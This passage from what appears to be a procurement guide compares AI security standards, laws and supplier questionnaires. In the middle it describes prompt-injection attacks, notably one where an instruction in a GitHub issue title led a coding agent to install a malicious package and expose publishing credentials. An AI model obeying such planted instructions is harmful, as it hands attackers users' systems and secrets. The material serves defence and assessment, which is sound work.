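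NIST has published very little of the series so far. A concept paper came out in August 2025, followed by the January outline, which covers only predictive AI and gives sample controls instead of a full set. NIST had planned to release a general overview and a full draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page listed neither when NIST updated it in October. A supplier that says its chatbot or agent complies with COSIS is claiming to follow an overlay that NIST hasn't published. The supplier may have carefully applied the ordinary SP 800-53 catalogue, which would be useful to know, but it should then say that it used the catalogue.

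### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP, the non-profit behind the CycloneDX format, is best known for ranked lists of ten security risks. OWASP (2026) released the latest list for applications built on language models in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Excessive agency, where a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs
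4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, where too many requests run up costs or block the service
7. Misinformation
8. Exposure of hidden context, such as the supplier's standing instructions
9. Weaknesses in embeddings and the indexes that store them
10. Improper output handling, where other software uses a model's output without checking it

OWASP based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For this one, it also used 7,714 incidents recorded in public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, as Cyber Security News reported. The practitioners' vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

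The two sources disagreed about prompt injection. It would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to companies fighting prompt injection so hard that few clean examples reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the danger, and the ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. Nor does it measure the risk to a particular customer's service. For a chatbot that answers questions from public web pages and has no tools, misinformation may be a bigger problem than the top three.

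OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers risks that arise when a model can act. These include attackers redirecting an agent's goals or poisoning its memory, misuse of the agent's tools, and failures that spread between agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the Agent Control Standard had been donated to it. The standard is meant to help organisations enforce limits on running agents.

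A list of controls specifies what a supplier should build, so that somebody else can check the result, whereas a list of risks only describes what could go wrong. Suppliers usually need several controls for each risk. To reduce prompt injection, a supplier might need a trained model, a filter, tight permissions and an approval step. The same control can also reduce other risks, as tight permissions do for excessive agency. A supplier that says it "covers the OWASP Top 10" may have one weak filter for the first item and a paragraph of policy for the others. OWASP's lists suggest mitigations, but only as advice. The software company CyberSaint notes in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* that neither list is a compliance framework.

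### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP sets out its controls in a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), and released version 1.0 in 2026. OWASP describes it as a catalogue of testable requirements. Its 12 chapters contain 191 requirements, covering training data, inputs, model changes, infrastructure, access, supply chain, outputs, embeddings, agents, attacks on models, monitoring, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

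Each AISVS requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-stakes internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make decisions with real consequences, and OWASP thinks most systems in live use should reach at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. A supplier that says it follows AISVS may have reached only Level 1, as checked by its own staff, so a customer should ask which level the supplier has reached and who checked.

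OWASP gives one requirement from the agent chapter as an example: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can test this by asking for the schedule and checking when the supplier last replaced the keys. But the requirement doesn't set a maximum time between rotations. A supplier that replaced its keys every five years would meet it, and a stolen key could stay useful for most of that time. The customer therefore has to ask how often the supplier replaces its keys, as well as whether it passed.

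OWASP expects customers to cite particular requirements from the standard when they evaluate suppliers. It recommends including the version number in each citation because the numbering may change, so the requirement above is cited as v1.0-C9.4.3. OWASP also maintains a research wiki that lists, for each requirement, the attacks it defends against, the evidence an assessor could collect, and known weaknesses in the available tools. Buyers without security specialists may find the wiki more useful than the standard, since it gives them an idea of what a good answer would contain.

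AISVS deliberately leaves out governance and risk assessment methods, which OWASP thinks other frameworks already cover well. It also doesn't tell a customer which requirements matter most for a particular service. A supplier sent all 191 requirements would probably rush its answers, so a customer should choose the chapters that match what it is buying.

### Comparing the documents

| Document | Subject | Binding force | Testability | Main gaps |
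|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The whole life of an AI system | Requirements and recommendations, for those who choose to follow it | Mixed. An assessor can look for a published policy but has no measure for "withstand". | No figures for how well a protection should work |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance | Low. It sets no conditions to pass or fail. | Accidents, insiders and the misuse of AI against others |
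| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's own security programme | Voluntary guidance, in draft | Low. Its outcomes are broad and its priorities adjustable. | Little about a particular supplier's product |
| NIST's control overlays | Controls for five uses of AI | Guidelines, mostly unpublished | Potentially high, because they build on detailed controls | No overlay yet for generative AI or agents |
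| OWASP's Top 10 lists | The most serious risks | Advice, to raise awareness | Low. They name problems and suggest remedies. | No requirements |
| OWASP's AISVS 1.0 | Technical security of AI systems | Voluntary requirements at three levels | High. OWASP wrote each requirement so that someone can verify it. | Governance, risk assessment and some important values |

### How specific each document is about prompt injection

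An attack on the AI coding tool Cline is a good test of these documents, some of which would have given Cline much more specific help than others. On GitHub, where many developers keep their code, members of the public can report a problem by opening an "issue". *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that an issue's title could carry an instruction that made Claude install a malicious package. An attacker could then tamper with stored files in Cline's release system and steal the credentials used to publish Cline's editor extension.

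The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside text, in its introduction, but none of its provisions mention it. Three provisions still apply: the system has to withstand adversarial attacks, developers have to check and clean inputs, and the AI should have only the permissions it needs. The permissions provision would have been the most useful to Cline, because a model that reads problem reports from strangers doesn't need a route to publishing credentials, but Cline would have had to make that connection itself.

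ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection by name and gives advice on detecting and mitigating it. An engineer who read it would be better prepared than one who had read only ETSI's provisions. But the advice is not mandatory, so a company could leave its practices unchanged without breaking any rule.

NIST offers the least guidance on this attack so far. The opening chapters of the draft profile mention protecting AI systems from "adversarial inputs" as one of several measures. The January outline proposes controls for validating inputs and filtering outputs, but these are for predictive systems. Advice for a coding agent belongs in the overlay on agents, which NIST has not published.

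OWASP's Top 10 puts prompt injection first and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, advises designers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. David C gives much the same advice. This advice fits Cline's problem very well, but a customer couldn't use it to decide whether a supplier had done enough.

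AISVS has the most specific controls. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists requirements for screening what tools return before it reaches the model, human approval of high-impact actions, isolation of tools, and a way to shut an agent down. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security assessments, and so has a reason to praise a standard that calls for them, but it is easy to see how the requirements could be tested. An assessor could open an issue with a command hidden in its title and see whether the agent ran it, asked a person first, or ignored it.

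Cline might still have passed despite the weakness, because installing a package is an ordinary step in programming and a supplier could easily decide that it isn't a high-impact action. A customer should therefore ask which actions the supplier classed as high-impact, and check that they include installing software, running commands and anything else that could reach a stored credential.

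## How the standards are written and what makes suppliers follow them

The published standards differ on prompt injection partly because they were written at different times and through different procedures. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year prompt injection got its name, and took four years. OWASP can issue a new list whenever its contributors finish one. The procedure also affects who can influence a standard and how much weight governments give it.

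### From first draft to published standard

ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. Their joint subcommittee on information security, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, was responsible for ISO/IEC 27090. National bodies comment on successive drafts and then vote. A late draft passes only if two-thirds of the countries taking an active part support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a 2026 blog post written while the text was at the final-draft stage, estimates that an ISO standard usually takes three years or more.

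ETSI moved faster because it started from a text governments had already worked on. In November 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies published guidelines for building AI systems securely. The British government drew on them for a code of practice, consulted on it in 2024, and published it in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

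A specification needs approval only within ETSI. To become a European standard, the text also had to pass a vote of national standards bodies, and ETSI published it as EN 304 223 in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British government planned to update its code to match the standard, which was based on that code. The document on how to assess a system against the standard was still in development then, so the first suppliers to claim compliance had no agreed way to prove it.

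NIST staff write a draft, collect comments and decide what to change, without a vote. Anyone can join a Slack group to debate the control overlays with the staff in charge. NIST proposed the overlays in August 2025, published an outline in January 2026 with about five weeks for initial comments, and had not published a full overlay by late October.

Private publishers set their own timetables. The company behind AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, revises it every quarter.

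### Slow consensus and fast revision

A national vote gives governments, buyers and competing suppliers a chance to object, and afterwards no single company can rewrite the text. This is a good reason for a law or a large contract to refer to a standard like ETSI's. A stable text also lets a supplier spend a year building what the standard requires without it changing halfway through, and lets a customer compare two assessments made a year apart.

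A standard written this slowly may be out of date when it is published. When work on ISO/IEC 27090 began, hardly any companies had AI agents reading their mail. But ISO27001security points out that some of what the standard leaves out was already predictable in 2022. A faster committee with the same scope would have left it out too.

Quarterly revision lets a publisher add a new attack within months, but it makes certificates harder to compare. Suppose one supplier earned its certificate in January and a competitor earned one with the same name in October. The October assessment may have included attacks that the January one did not. The competitor could have better security, or it could just have applied later. A customer should ask both suppliers which version of the standard they were tested against and when, and ask the first whether it has since passed the newer requirements.

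Some parts of the subject change faster than others. The rule that a program should have only the access it needs is much older than chatbots and will probably outlast the current ones, so a standard that is revised slowly can cover it. A list of attacks to try against an agent becomes outdated quickly. It seems best to use a slowly revised standard for permissions, records, patching and the division of duties, and a recent test plan for attacks. A customer that relies on only one of them will have either outdated tests or requirements that keep changing.

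### Who writes the drafts

National bodies send experts to ISO's committees, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. A large software company or consultancy can spare someone for years of meetings more easily than a hospital that has bought one chatbot. Companies can join ETSI directly. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the contributors to EN 304 223 only as international organisations, government bodies and experts in cybersecurity and AI. It quotes the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, as saying that the work lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. That is a strong claim, given that the standard never specifies how often a protection may fail.

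Without suppliers, a committee might require things that nobody can build. But suppliers also have an interest in weakening requirements, by turning a "shall" into a "should" or using a verb like "withstand" without specifying a number. The finished text doesn't record who asked for which wording, so a customer can't tell whether a provision is weak because of a technical difficulty or a commercial objection.

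The EU has tried to limit this influence with a 2022 law that lets only national standards bodies take the main decisions on European standards that the European Commission has requested. No such rule applies to guidance that the industry publishes itself. CoSAI's founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all suppliers and so have an interest in which responsibilities its framework marks as "shared" between supplier and customer.

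### The EU AI Act and harmonised standards

Laws can give suppliers a reason to follow a voluntary standard. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

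High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant or office chatbot is usually not high-risk. But a customer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, with the provider's duties, including the one on cybersecurity.

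Article 15 sets a goal and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's *Official Journal*. A supplier that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. A supplier may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Most lawyers would advise following the standard to get the presumption, so the standards are close to compulsory in practice, although they are legally voluntary.

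For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the Act lets the supplier assess its own compliance, so the presumption does not mean that an outsider has audited the system. Customers who see a declaration of conformity should therefore ask who did the assessment and whether they can read the results.

EN 304 223 is a European standard on AI security, but it doesn't give the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act, and they have been drafting a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (the "pr" marks a draft). They missed the original deadline of April 2025 for the whole set. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to get the standards out sooner, which included skipping the final national vote on a standard if an earlier vote had gone well. This gave up some of the legitimacy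 of a slower process.

Because of the delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They had been due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review. A supplier that advertises in 2026 that its recruitment tool "meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements" is giving its own interpretation of a duty that doesn't apply yet. The customer can ask which standard the supplier used and whether the *Official Journal* lists it.

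### US government purchasing

The US government can influence suppliers as a customer, by refusing to buy from those that don't meet its conditions. Its best-known condition for AI comes from an executive order of July 2025, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). This condition has little to do with security, since a model could meet it and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

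M-25-22, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, is closer to what a private customer would want. It told agencies to include a term in their AI contracts that bars suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Any customer can ask for the same term, and a supplier that has accepted it from the government will find it hard to call it unreasonable.

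Cloud services that hold federal data generally also need authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP. The traditional route requires a supplier to put in place a set of controls from NIST's SP 800-53, have an independent assessor test them, and keep reporting on its security. In 2025 FedRAMP began a faster route, called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. That year FedRAMP also gave priority to AI chat services meant for everyday use by federal staff.

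FedRAMP authorisation is good evidence about access control, encryption, logging and patching. It is much weaker evidence about prompt injection, because NIST wrote the underlying controls for information systems in general and hasn't finished the overlays that would adapt them to chatbots and agents. If FedRAMP required those overlays once NIST finished them, suppliers would have to follow them to keep their government business. Private customers can look up a service in FedRAMP's public list, but they should check which product the authorisation covers, because suppliers often run a separate version for the government, with different servers and fewer features.

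### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including whether they hack into systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

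No law requires any of this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the accord's text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

The companies also had a large part in writing the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, though two news organisations reached the same conclusion separately. Two of the sources said government officials also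 helped shape the text. Leaders from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord had no dates at first. A government task force set up to oversee AI began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed the following deadlines, which the White House published (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

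| Deadline | Commitment by each company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls have to work |
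| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same at every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the meeting is late or finds a failure |

Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably use. Those standards are also internal to each company, so unless the six companies agree on a common text, an auditor at one may approve a control that would fail at another. They could agree on one at the regular meetings about standards that the accord commits them to hold.

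The White House's wording also leaves the auditors' role unclear. Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a model day to day is part of the company's controls, so somebody else should check whether the monitoring works. The statement may just be loosely drafted, but a customer should find out which job the auditor has.

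Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independence, and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable result. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The objection is still right, because financial auditors have had such rules for decades and the accord does not yet include them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

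Even a rigorous audit under the accord would leave some of a customer's questions unanswered. The accord covers whether a frontier model behaves dangerously, such as by helping with biological weapons or breaking into other systems. The published commitments don't cover how long a supplier keeps prompts, whether it separates one customer's documents from another's, or what an agent may do with a mailbox. They also bind only the six signatories. A company that buys Microsoft 365 Copilot gets no promise from Microsoft under the accord, even if a signatory developed the model Copilot uses.

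None of the deadlines requires a company to show customers the auditor's findings, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. From January 2027, customers can at least ask their supplier who audited the model's developer, which standards the auditor used, what was out of scope, and whether they may read the report. A developer could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before there are any findings, so "we have appointed an independent auditor" is not evidence that any control works.

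## Questionnaires and supplier self-assessments

A customer ready to buy can't wait for a model developer's auditor, so it usually starts by sending the supplier a questionnaire. The completed form is a self-assessment. Questionnaires were the most common method in RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, a survey of professionals who assess suppliers. Of those surveyed, 84% used questionnaires and 12% used nothing else.

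### How a questionnaire fits into a purchase

An insurer that wants an AI service to read customers' emails and draft replies could use the workbook described in FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024). Financial firms share information about security threats through FS-ISAC.

The insurer first rates the purchase's risk from 1 to 3 in each of five areas: what it will use the service for, how closely the service connects to its business, whether confidential data is involved, how much a failure would disrupt it, and its potential exposure. The highest rating decides how many questions the supplier gets. An assistant that writes to customers rates a 3, so this supplier gets the full set. A tool for experiments with invented data might get the shortest set.

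By default, the workbook adds questions about data retention only at level 3, although level 2 already covers services that receive confidential data in prompts. A buyer at level 2 should add those questions itself, which the workbook allows.

Next the insurer sends the questions and collects evidence. The ACLU tells suppliers to indicate what evidence supports each answer, and asks for the name and role of whoever filled in the form. Someone at the insurer then has to read the documents, because a test report that predates the current model, or a policy written for another product, does not support the answer it came with.

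FS-ISAC leaves scoring to each institution, and its workbook produces no risk rating. Adding up points would be a mistake for a service like this one, because ninety good answers about passwords and backups don't make up for one that reveals customers' documents are stored in a shared index with no filter. It is safer to choose in advance a few questions that the supplier has to answer well, regardless of its other answers.

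If an answer falls short, the insurer can set a condition instead of rejecting the supplier. It might keep the assistant away from medical claims until the supplier provides a missing test report. Conditions work best before the contract is signed, while the supplier still wants the sale, but many buyers start using a supplier before the necessary fixes are complete. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on supplier risk. Only 16% said their organisation completed at least 90% of the fixes before starting to use a supplier, and 18% said it completed none.

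Finally, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether to buy. FS-ISAC advises keeping the risk ratings and answers together as a dated record and repeating the assessment periodically.

### The AI Controls Matrix and the AI-CAIQ

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes the most detailed free questionnaire of this kind, the AI-CAIQ. It is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls first released in July 2025. Version 1.1 of the matrix, from June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The accompanying AI-CAIQ has 320 questions, so some controls have more than one.

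The matrix contains all of the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, which supplies 17 of the 18 domains. The other domain, Model Security, has 13 controls on matters such as protecting a model's weights. More AI controls appear throughout the older domains, but much of the questionnaire covers data centres, staff devices and other ordinary subjects.

For each control, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives the text of the control, one or more questions, and space for the supplier to justify its answer and provide evidence. The first control, A&A-01, requires a supplier to maintain policies and procedures for audits and to review them "at least annually, or upon significant changes". The questionnaire gives a sample question that fits this control, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A supplier that reviewed its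 policies in January and replaced its model in March could truthfully answer yes, even if it had not reviewed them again. The question omits significant changes, the part of the control that matters most for AI, so a customer should ask for the date of the last review and what prompted it.

AIS-15, the control closest to prompt injection, has a more serious problem. It requires "mechanisms enabling the model to clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the supplier's standing instructions. No supplier can fully meet a literal reading of this requirement, because language models have no divide between these kinds of text, as David C of the NCSC explained. Under a looser reading, any supplier that puts markers around outside text can claim to comply.

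The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) favours the loose reading, suggesting markers, tags and standard templates. Its six general guidelines for AIS-15 cover policies, roles, documents, reviews, training and quality checks, and only the last mentions testing with adversarial inputs. A supplier with excellent paperwork could convincingly describe how it follows most of them even if its assistant is vulnerable.

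The matrix divides responsibility among five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider (which works between the models and the applications), application provider and AI customer. In the insurer's purchase, the supplier of the email assistant is the application provider and the insurer is the AI customer. Under AIS-15, the supplier should tag what users type before passing it on, the model provider has its own duties for what happens next, and the insurer normally has no duties.

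Other controls do give the customer work. A&A-02 requires the supplier to arrange an independent assessment at least once a year, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells the customer to read the result and look for gaps that affect its own use. Because each company's assessment covers its own role, the assistant supplier's answers may be complete but contain very little about the model. The insurer should ask whether the model developer has filled in the form too.

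### The public registry and automated scoring

A supplier can publish its completed AI-CAIQ in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, which anyone can search. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* calls this Level 1. Level 2 adds an outside audit or certificate. The registry lets a supplier answer once for all its customers, and lets a customer rule out a supplier without contacting it. Competitors and former employees can also challenge a public answer.

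Customers should check which version of the form a supplier used. The registry accepted version 1.0.2 in October 2025, when the Alliance published *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), and some published answers may still follow that version.

Suppliers can also submit their answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses a language model to grade them. If the answers pass, the supplier gets a badge in the registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge means that a self-assessment met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The Alliance launched the service for cloud suppliers in June 2025 and extended it to AI that November.

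A machine can detect some problems from the text of a supplier's answers, such as an answer that avoids the question, a policy with no owner, or a promise to delete logs after 30 days in one place and 90 in another. Busy customers often miss these. But the machine has no access to the supplier's systems, so if one supplier describes a control it runs and another copies the description without building the control, both will probably get the same score.

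The rules for resubmission make this worse. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that, at launch, Alliance members could submit as often as they liked and other suppliers could revise and resubmit up to 10 times. After each attempt, the supplier received a private report with a score for every question. The supplier could use the report to fix its security, but rewriting the answers would be quicker. The scoring model also reads text written by people who want a high score, like the recruiter's model that read applicants' CVs, so the Alliance has to guard against hidden instructions in the answers.

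A badge is therefore a reason to expect readable answers, but customers still need to read them, especially because the published listing doesn't include the private scores.

### Which questionnaire suits which buyer

Large companies often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from the industry group Shared Assessments. Its full version has several hundred questions in about twenty domains, according to Rescana's *SIG Questionnaire*, and users need a licence. The 2024 edition added an AI domain, as Mitratech's *SIG 2024* describes. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* added references to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The SIG's strength is that a company can assess its payroll firm, cloud host and chatbot supplier in the same way.

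Suppliers fill in the ACLU's very different form only if their product has generative AI that the ACLU can't turn off. The form supplements the ACLU's ordinary security review. Six of its 53 questions are in the security section. Most of the others ask about training data (including who labelled it and under what working conditions), privacy, copyright, bias and environmental effects. One security question asks whether the supplier has tested its AI features against attackers, but a supplier can answer by ticking "yes". An earlier question is more useful because it asks for copies of any such tests.

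The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* is the easiest of these questionnaires to use. It is six pages long and written in plain language. After each group of questions, it lists what a good answer should contain and what to get in writing. It also covers subjects that security specialists tend to forget, such as whether the business could keep working if the supplier discontinued the product. But it doesn't mention prompt injection, so a firm buying an AI agent would have to add questions about it.

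| Questionnaire | Buyer it suits | What that buyer should add |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | An organisation with security staff that is making an important purchase | Test results for the particular product |
| SIG | A large company with many kinds of supplier | Detailed questions about models and agents |
| FS-ISAC | A bank or insurer that needs a record of its decision | Questions about agents, since the guide dates from February 2024 |
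| ACLU | A charity or public body worried about the people its AI affects | A full security review |
| Australian list | A small firm with no security specialist | Two or three questions about prompt injection and permissions |

A small firm would gain little by sending out the AI-CAIQ, because it would have nobody to read 320 answers. It could still look up a supplier's published form and read the dozen answers it needs.

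### One question worked through

The insurer's draft questionnaire asks, "Do you protect against prompt injection?" Every supplier can say yes, including one whose only protection is a sentence telling the model to ignore suspicious emails. The insurer needs a question that can't be answered properly without a scope, a date, a document and a number:

"What share of prompt injection attempts succeeded in your latest test of the email assistant, with the model version and tools we would use? Please give the date of the test, the number of attempts and who made them, and attach the report."

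The scope stops the supplier from answering about a different product. The date lets the insurer check whether the model has changed since then. The number is the attack success rate, and the report should describe the attack attempts used to calculate it.

The first supplier writes, "Yes. We take prompt injection very seriously and use several layers of industry-leading protection in line with the OWASP Top 10." This answer is weak because it includes no product, date, document or number, and the OWASP list it cites contains no requirements. The original question was useless because this would have been an acceptable reply to it. The insurer should ask once more, with a deadline, and then assume that the supplier has no test results.

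The second writes, "The developer of our model measured an attack success rate of 1.4% in May 2026. Its report is attached." This answer is middling because the insurer can check the figure, but the figure covers only the model and not the supplier's instructions, the insurer's mailboxes or the tool that sends email. The insurer should ask for a test of the assistant itself and find out whether the supplier still uses the model version tested in May.

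The third supplier writes, "In October 2026 an outside firm attempted 1,200 attacks on the email assistant, using the version we would supply to you, with search and sending turned on. Of these, 31 (2.6%) succeeded. Twenty-two distorted a draft, and nine sent customer data to an outside address. We now allow sending only to approved recipients, and the firm repeated the nine attacks without success. We have not tested attachments. The full report is attached."

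The third supplier's answer is strong, although its success rate is nearly twice the second supplier's. The two rates come from different tests on different things, so a scoring sheet that gave more points for a lower rate would rank these suppliers in the wrong order. The third supplier also explains what its failures led to, which limit it added and what it hasn't tested.

The insurer should still check that the report gives the same version, tools and totals as the answer. The new limit stopped nine known attacks in the repeat test, but an attacker might find another that works. The insurer could reasonably buy the assistant with attachments turned off, make the limit on recipients a term of the contract, and require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

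### What surveys show about accuracy

There is little good evidence on how often suppliers' answers are wrong. To measure this, researchers would have to compare a sample of completed questionnaires with the suppliers' systems. The two main surveys instead asked customers for their opinions and experiences, and both had sponsors with something to sell.

RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 people in 2020, about two-thirds of them in financial services. Many had attended workshops run by RiskRecon, which sells security ratings that compete with questionnaires. Only 34% said they believed suppliers' answers, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met their security requirements. Yet respondents reported that in 81% of the programmes, at least three-quarters of suppliers passed the questionnaire with no exceptions.

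That gap doesn't prove that suppliers lie. The researchers suggest that a supplier can truthfully say it repairs security flaws while doing it too badly to protect the customer. A yes-or-no question would not show how well the supplier repairs them. Respondents were about equally suspicious however many questions they asked, so longer questionnaires did not seem to increase their trust.

The sponsors' press release, *Joint Cyentia/RiskRecon Research Reveals the Need for Third Party Risk Management Programs*, presented the survey's 14% figure as confidence in the accuracy of suppliers' answers, which the report did not measure. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) also gives the 34% figure, with no visible sample or date. That figure probably comes from the same 154 people.

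The larger 2026 survey covers delay in more detail. Its sponsor, ProcessUnity, sells software for assessing suppliers. Respondents said that 27% of their suppliers never replied, and about 60% of respondents typically waited four months or longer for an answer. An AI supplier could replace its model more than once in that time. Of the organisations surveyed, 53% believed their assessments were effective, but only 49% measured whether they were.

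Ninety percent of the organisations had suffered at least one security incident through a supplier in the past year. This is weak evidence against questionnaires, since the survey did not show how many incidents the organisations would have had if they had not used questionnaires. Neither survey was specifically about AI suppliers, whose answers could be more or less accurate than average.

### The case against questionnaires, and the reply

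Critics say questionnaires reward suppliers for being good at filling in forms. In Forrester's *The Third-Party Risk Questionnaire Equation Doesn’t Add Up*, a former security chief recalls forms with more than 500 badly written questions and unrealistic deadlines. Sales or legal staff sometimes controlled the replies and rejected sensible corrections because they mainly wanted to finish. This is one person's experience, but a large supplier with a library of approved answers will look better on paper than a small one whose engineers are busy fixing problems.

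AI could weaken questionnaires further. In ProcessUnity's survey, 44% of organisations already used AI to help with their assessments. If the supplier also uses AI to write its answers, both companies could complete the assessment without anyone thinking about the service.

Defenders reply that written answers have consequences. A customer can return to them after an incident, and a false answer may support a legal claim, depending on the law and the contract. Many contracts exclude any statement outside the signed text, so the customer should copy any answer it relies on into the contract. Questions can also expose gaps that the supplier didn't know about. For example, asking who can read the misuse logs may show both the customer and the supplier that nobody at the supplier knows.

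Legal liability for false answers is a convincing reason to trust answers to specific questions, but a much less convincing reason to trust long checklists. A supplier takes little legal risk by agreeing that it "protects against prompt injection", because almost any safeguard would make the statement true. It takes a real risk if it falsely states that an outside firm made 1,200 prompt injection attempts in October.

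A shorter questionnaire would address much of the criticism. The former security chief at Forrester advises customers not to ask about anything that a current and relevant certificate already covers. Bregkou's comparison of the AI Controls Matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 could help customers identify those questions. It found no gap for 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for five. However, it compares only the wording of the two documents, so a customer should drop a question only after checking that the supplier's certificate covers the service being bought.

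## Audit reports and certificates

Customers can rely more on a supplier's answers when an outsider has checked them. For business software, the usual outside check is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm tests the supplier's controls and reports the results. Many suppliers also hold certificates, which are shorter than these reports and usually give customers less information.

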